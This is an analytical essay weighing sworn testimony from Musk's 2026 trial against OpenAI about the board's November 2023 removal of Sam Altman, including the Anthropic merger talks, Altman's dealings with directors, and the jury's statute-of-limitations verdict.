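The passage that Toner called false concerned the weekend after the firing. Sutskever testified that on a call that Saturday, or possibly Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. A second call followed with Anthropic's leaders, including, as he remembered, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela. The Information's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks* noted that both had left senior posts at OpenAI in 2020. Sutskever said that Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that the discussions continued only "extremely briefly".

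Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", or at least "none were unsupportive", and he recalled that "Helen was the most supportive". He could not definitely remember whether anyone had argued for the merger, and he did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her.

Some of the coverage dropped these qualifications. Marketing AI Institute wrote in *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* that Sutskever had identified Toner "as suggesting the merger", which he had not. The article also included Toner's reply, in which she wrote, "I wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen," and disagreed with his recollection that other directors had supported a merger.

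#### Who made contact

Sutskever left open which side approached the other first, but he assumed either way that Toner was OpenAI's contact. Her denial contradicts that assumption but is consistent with his statement that she told the board about the proposal, which she did not dispute. He may have mistakenly assumed that she arranged the proposal because she told the board about it.

Reporting from the time suggests that OpenAI made the first approach. The Information's *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* (2023) cited a person with direct knowledge who said that the board had approached Dario Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Amodei quickly declined the job. An agency story carried by TechCentral, *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023), also said that the board made the approach. Palazzolo wrote in *Anthropic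 Goes It Alone* that the idea "didn't get very far".

This conflicts with Sutskever's statement that Anthropic reached out with the proposal. The 2023 reporting is probably more reliable. Its sources are anonymous, but it appeared within days of the event, and Sutskever had just said that he did not know who contacted whom. According to Reuters, he also told the jury that he had avoided the internet for most of that weekend and had not known at first about Microsoft's plan to take in Altman and the staff.

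The Information's report does not conflict with Toner's denial, because "the board" does not have to mean her. With Altman and Brockman gone, four directors remained. If neither Toner nor Sutskever arranged the call, then McCauley, D'Angelo or somebody acting for the board did, unless Anthropic initiated contact. This is only a process of elimination, and it assumes that Toner's denial is true.

#### Who supported it

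The disagreement over support is harder to settle, but Toner's own testimony narrows it. In the video deposition that the jury watched in May 2026, she said the board had discussed both a merger and making Amodei OpenAI's chief executive. "I thought it was an option worth considering among our set of difficult options," she said, according to The Verge's live coverage (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

Toner could think the merger worth considering without supporting it. But she might well have seemed "a lot more supportive" to a colleague who wanted to reject it outright, and the phrase "none were unsupportive" describes her position quite accurately. Much of the dispute may therefore be about the word "supportive". Her post on X was brisker than her testimony and gave no hint that she had been open to the idea. Heath dates her deposition only to 2025, so it is unclear whether she had already described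 that openness under oath when she replied to Sutskever.

The circumstances make Toner's interest in the merger easier to understand. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a machine-written summary of an AOL story and so a weak source for exact wording, adds that Toner described a late-night call when OpenAI's whole executive team was threatening to resign. Murati was no longer willing to serve as interim chief executive. McCauley testified that Murati got cold feet after the employees revolted. According to the same summary, the former directors called the merger "extremely risky". If that wording is accurate, it favours Toner's version, since people seldom talk that way about a plan they were keen on. Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

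Sutskever's claim that Toner was the director most supportive of merging with Anthropic depends on his memory alone. When he testified in person on 11 May 2026, he confirmed that the remaining directors had met with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. According to Reuters, he said he was "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company, which is milder than his earlier "very unhappy". Reuters did not report him saying anything that day about Toner's view.

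#### Did the merger have anything to do with the firing?

Sutskever's testimony gives little support to the theory that Toner's links to Anthropic's circle, her paper and the merger call were part of a plan, though they can look that way when put side by side, as Eddy put them. Sutskever liked the merger less than anyone, yet he dated the proposal to after the firing and said he had wanted Altman out for at least a year because of how Altman treated his executives. Mowshowitz found Toner's correction highly credible and thought the merger was unrelated to the other events.

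He is probably right that it played no part in the decision to dismiss Altman, but it had a lot to do with what came next. The directors had removed one chief executive and were losing his replacement, and Amodei was a former senior colleague who already ran an AI company.

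## What did Toner's own testimony add, and how did it stand up to questioning?

Toner gave a deposition in 2025. The court unsealed parts of it in January 2026, along with thousands of other pages of evidence (Heath, 2026, *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury in Oakland watched video extracts on 6 and 7 May 2026. Those extracts may differ from the unsealed pages, which provide the fullest wording of the testimony below.

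Toner testified about specific emails and phone calls, whereas in 2024 she had mostly spoken of what "we" learned and decided. Much of her testimony concerned Altman's attempts to influence who sat on the board that supervised him.

### The search for new directors

Before the firing, the directors had been trying to add members to a shrinking board. According to Heath, they considered four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. None joined. When a lawyer asked Toner whether Altman had been dragging his feet, she called that "a fair description". She also said he had "contributed to us significantly being deadlocked" over adding a safety expert. As she remembered it, he generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background".

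Toner took part in these discussions, so she knew firsthand whom Altman proposed and how the search stalled, but she could only infer that he was delaying it on purpose. He may have believed that a fast-growing company needed directors with business experience, and a six-member board deadlocks only if both sides refuse to compromise. Her word "contributed" is consistent with both points.

Bret Taylor, one of the people Altman had favoured, became chairman under the deal that brought Altman back and then helped to commission the WilmerHale review. D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor during the earlier search. In her deposition, Tasha McCauley recalled, with much hesitation, that Taylor may himself have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict of interest. That account is third-hand, but McCauley also said that she had doubted at the time whether Taylor could make disinterested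 decisions about Altman.

### The attempt to remove D'Angelo

D'Angelo's company, Quora, has a product called Poe that lets people use language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. Toner said he became a more engaged director after the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022. Over the following months, the directors discussed which conflicts of interest would be unacceptable and settled on close involvement with a company that trained its own advanced models in competition with OpenAI. Quora trained no such models, so Toner was surprised when Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and that he seemed to need to step down.

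She replied that D'Angelo did not meet the test they had agreed on. Brockman then argued instead that having D'Angelo as both a customer and a director made communication difficult inside the company. Toner phoned Altman and urged him to raise the problem with D'Angelo before anyone talked of removing D'Angelo. Altman agreed, and the matter seemed settled. She later found out that Altman had either never had the conversation or had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of Anthropic's models.

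Toner saw the emails and was on the call. She must have learned how Altman followed it up from someone else, most likely D'Angelo, and she left open which version was right. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse because he had been providing more active governance". That inference is reasonable, since the second reason appeared only after she had dealt with the first, but others are possible. The two reasons came from different men, and a director whose company buys from OpenAI while also offering its rivals' models is an awkward colleague even if he passes the board's test.

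The episode helps explain why the independent directors reacted so strongly in October 2023 when they learned that Altman had misquoted McCauley to get Toner off the board. They had already seen him try to remove an independent director six months earlier. The sworn testimony about the episode also supports Hao's portrayal of Toner as someone who tried procedure first.

### The Startup Fund and the donation to Will Hurd

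The directors found out about the Startup Fund because some founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how it was structured and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board, including Altman, to understand it better, and the directors learned in the exchange that followed that Altman owned the fund. Toner knew of the dinner only from D'Angelo, but she followed the exchange herself.

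Toner said the directors worried first that OpenAI's investors might see none of the benefit from the fund, even though OpenAI was contributing to it and giving engineering help to its start-ups. Their second concern was Altman's failure to disclose that he owned the fund, a failure she had described on the podcast. Her account differs from the popular image of a board indifferent to OpenAI's investors.

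Toner said that Altman had a "financial stake" in the fund. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's live blog (Lopatto and Field, 2026), reports that Altman disputed this at the trial, testifying that he never received any money from the fund. He said he was temporarily its general partner (the party that legally runs a fund) because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity and anyone else would have faced "adverse tax consequences". If Altman is right, Toner inferred a personal interest from his legal ownership. His account still doesn't explain why the directors had to learn of it from a question at a dinner, and their main complaint was that they hadn't been told.

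There is less evidence about Will Hurd. Toner testified that Altman suggested personally giving Hurd's election campaign what she believed was several hundred thousand dollars, while still expecting Hurd to return to the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo all called the idea very inappropriate, and Altman did not go ahead. Hurd had left Congress in January 2021 and had already served as an OpenAI director before he ran for president in 2023, though Heath describes him as a congressman in talks to join the board.

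Toner knew firsthand about the proposal and the objections to it. She did not know whether Altman had mentioned the money to Hurd, and said only that he might have. She said the idea showed "total disregard for the board's independence". That is an overstatement, because a chief executive with total disregard for the directors would hardly have told them of his plan, or dropped it when they objected. But Hurd could not easily have supervised a man who had just paid for his campaign, and Altman apparently did not see this until three directors pointed it out.

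### How the removal began

Robertson and colleagues reported from the courtroom that Toner testified the events leading to Altman's removal began when Sutskever came forward with serious concerns about him. In 2024 she had not said who approached whom. Her sworn answer agrees with both books that nobody had recruited Sutskever.

Toner said that no single act led to the decision. The directors used the phrase "a pattern of behavior", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Toner said the pattern covered Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his "manipulation of board processes" and the concerns that two of his senior managers had raised about him, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. While the video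 was playing, one Verge reporter summarised the removal as "primarily" about the Startup Fund, but Toner's words do not support that ranking.

A pattern of dishonesty is a fair reason to dismiss a chief executive, because a board cannot do its job if it cannot rely on what he tells it. A pattern is also hard for the board to announce and for the executive to answer. Altman could have used documents to dispute a single accusation of lying in a day, but he could do little to rebut a conclusion that three people had reached by comparing notes over several weeks and a fourth had reached long before.

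Toner repeated what she had said on the podcast about the launch of ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, then a director, told the jury that the whole board had raised concerns about the launch, though she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

### What McCauley and Murati confirmed

McCauley's video testimony followed Toner's on 7 May. She said the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, which were his resistance to oversight, his lies and the worries of senior leaders, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). These categories are nearly the same as Toner's. In the unsealed pages, a lawyer put six incidents to McCauley one by one, and she agreed that each had added to the board's concerns. They were the stalled search for a safety expert, the GPT-4 approvals, the India test, the ChatGPT launch, the false claim that McCauley wanted Toner gone, and the false claim that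 OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review.

The six do not include D'Angelo's seat, the Startup Fund or the Hurd donation, but that may mean little because the lawyer chose the list. The agreement between Toner and McCauley should not count for much either. They had discussed the case against Altman for weeks and later wrote an article about it together, so they would naturally describe it in the same terms. McCauley is a stronger witness on what she knew first-hand. She was the director Altman had misquoted, and she had seen screenshots supporting the charge about GPT-4 Turbo.

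Mira Murati's testimony helps Toner more, because Murati turned against the board within days of Altman's removal. She testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Under Threat of Perjury* that a lawyer asked her whether Altman had told the truth when he said the legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and she answered "no".

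Murati did not think this meant Altman should go. She said her concerns were "completely management related" and that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes an exhibit that supports her first claim, a list of complaints dated September 2022 and apparently shared with Altman, about constant panic, changing priorities and his habit of going around her. It reads like the work of an exasperated manager who wanted to fix her job. Toner and her colleagues used Murati's evidence to support a conclusion she did not share, and they seem not to have realised this until they had made her interim chief executive.

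Toner was scathing about Murati's conduct after the firing, calling her "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive". She testified that Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". She also said Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much she had influenced the directors in their conversations.

Murati's text messages give this some support. In the early hours of Monday 20 November, she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". So they had explained themselves to her by then, which answers at least part of Mowshowitz's criticism that they had not. In the same exchange, though, she told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi". This was a hostile paraphrase written during a crisis, and it conflicts with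 Toner's insistence that they were trying to hold the company together. But it does show how badly the directors had failed to persuade the executive they most needed, whose signature was the first on the employees' letter. Having chosen her, they should have made sure before the announcement that she would defend the decision.

### The case against the board

Questioning shown to the jury on 7 May turned to steps the directors had not taken. Field and Lopatto reported that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, pulled either man's personnel file, or sought input from Microsoft, other investors or customers. They also wrote that Toner sometimes smiled when the questions annoyed her. The live blog doesn't include her reasons for the omissions, but some of her earlier statements are relevant.

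The charge about investors is the easiest to answer. OpenAI's investors had accepted that the mission came first, and they had no vote on the chief executive. Consulting Microsoft would also have been a serious risk, since Altman dealt with it constantly. But the directors did need to think about how Microsoft would react. Within three days of the firing, it had offered jobs to Altman and his staff.

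In 2024, Toner gave two reasons why the board had not heard Altman's side. She said that he would have done everything he could to undermine the board had he known of its plan, and that he had an innocent explanation for every incident. The first reason justifies keeping the plan secret until the vote, but not withholding the reasons afterwards, when he could no longer prevent his removal. The second is weaker, because innocent explanations are sometimes true, and the directors could have checked his against Murati's screenshots. WilmerHale had made much the same criticism in its review. The personnel files matter less because they would have contained little about what Altman told the board, though they might have helped the directors judge the complaints about his management.

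Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. He was also criticising himself, since he had voted with the others. Toner was less open than he was to the charge of relying on second-hand reports, because she had spoken to Murati directly. Murati has since confirmed the story about GPT-4 Turbo under oath, so the evidence has held up better than the directors had reason to expect from the checking they did.

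Murati concluded that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent, according to Robertson and colleagues. She wanted a fuller justification from the directors, but she never told OpenAI's staff what she had told the directors. The employees' letter, which Hugging Face hosts in a collection of trial exhibits, also went into evidence on the day the jury first saw Toner. Its signatories, who had much less information than Murati, complained about the process too.

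Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified on 11 May. The reported parts of his testimony dealt with the consequences of the firing and included no judgement on how the directors reached their decision. He found it "very concerning" that people leaving OpenAI were talking about creating a new company, and he wanted to make sure Microsoft could "hang onto the band".

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, supported the board's grounds for acting. He testified that a nonprofit's directors may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. He also said they could not accept a false statement that a model needed no safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. That point matters because a missed review may not have made anyone less safe, given that Toner herself had described the safety board's methods as only becoming "somewhat less slapdash"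 over time. Schizer was Musk's witness, paid $1,500 an hour, and he was answering hypothetical questions that assumed Musk's version of the facts. His reported testimony also covers only the reasons for a dismissal, not how the directors carried this one out.

### What Altman said about the directors

Altman testified on 12 May that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain why. He was completely shocked, and warned them that announcing his removal on OpenAI's blog would cause turmoil. According to Lopatto and Field, he recalled calling it "a terrible way to execute" their decision. The directors replied that it was too late to stop it. He returned although he was still very angry and expected to have to "clean up a mess I didn't make".

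Altman was right about the blog post. His account of the conversation is also plausible, because the directors told the staff and the public no more than he says they told him.

Altman was less convincing on whether he had misled the board. He said he felt badly about the "misunderstandings" with them. That word may fit the Startup Fund, where he offered an explanation, but it does not fit the remark he attributed to McCauley, which she denied making. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Molo then spent more than ten minutes on the people who had called Altman a liar, until the judge wanted to move on.

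### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find against Musk. It decided that he had sued too late under the statute of limitations, which set a deadline of two or three years depending on the claim, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Musk had filed the case in August 2024.

The finding about the deadline ended the case without a ruling on whether OpenAI had wronged Musk. Such a ruling would have revealed little about Altman's removal in November 2023. The claims against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI that the judge had sent towards trial were for breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. They concerned Musk's donations and OpenAI's shift towards profit. Nobody had asked the jury to decide whether the four directors were entitled to dismiss Altman or had handled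 his dismissal well.

Musk used Toner's testimony mainly to try to show that Altman could not be trusted and to support his request that Altman be removed from OpenAI's leadership. During McCauley's video testimony, a Verge reporter remarked that it had no bearing on whether anyone had made promises to Musk. The judge had said before the trial that the case was partly about whether jurors would find the witnesses credible. But the jurors based their verdict on when Musk filed the suit, so it does not show whether they believed Toner or Altman.
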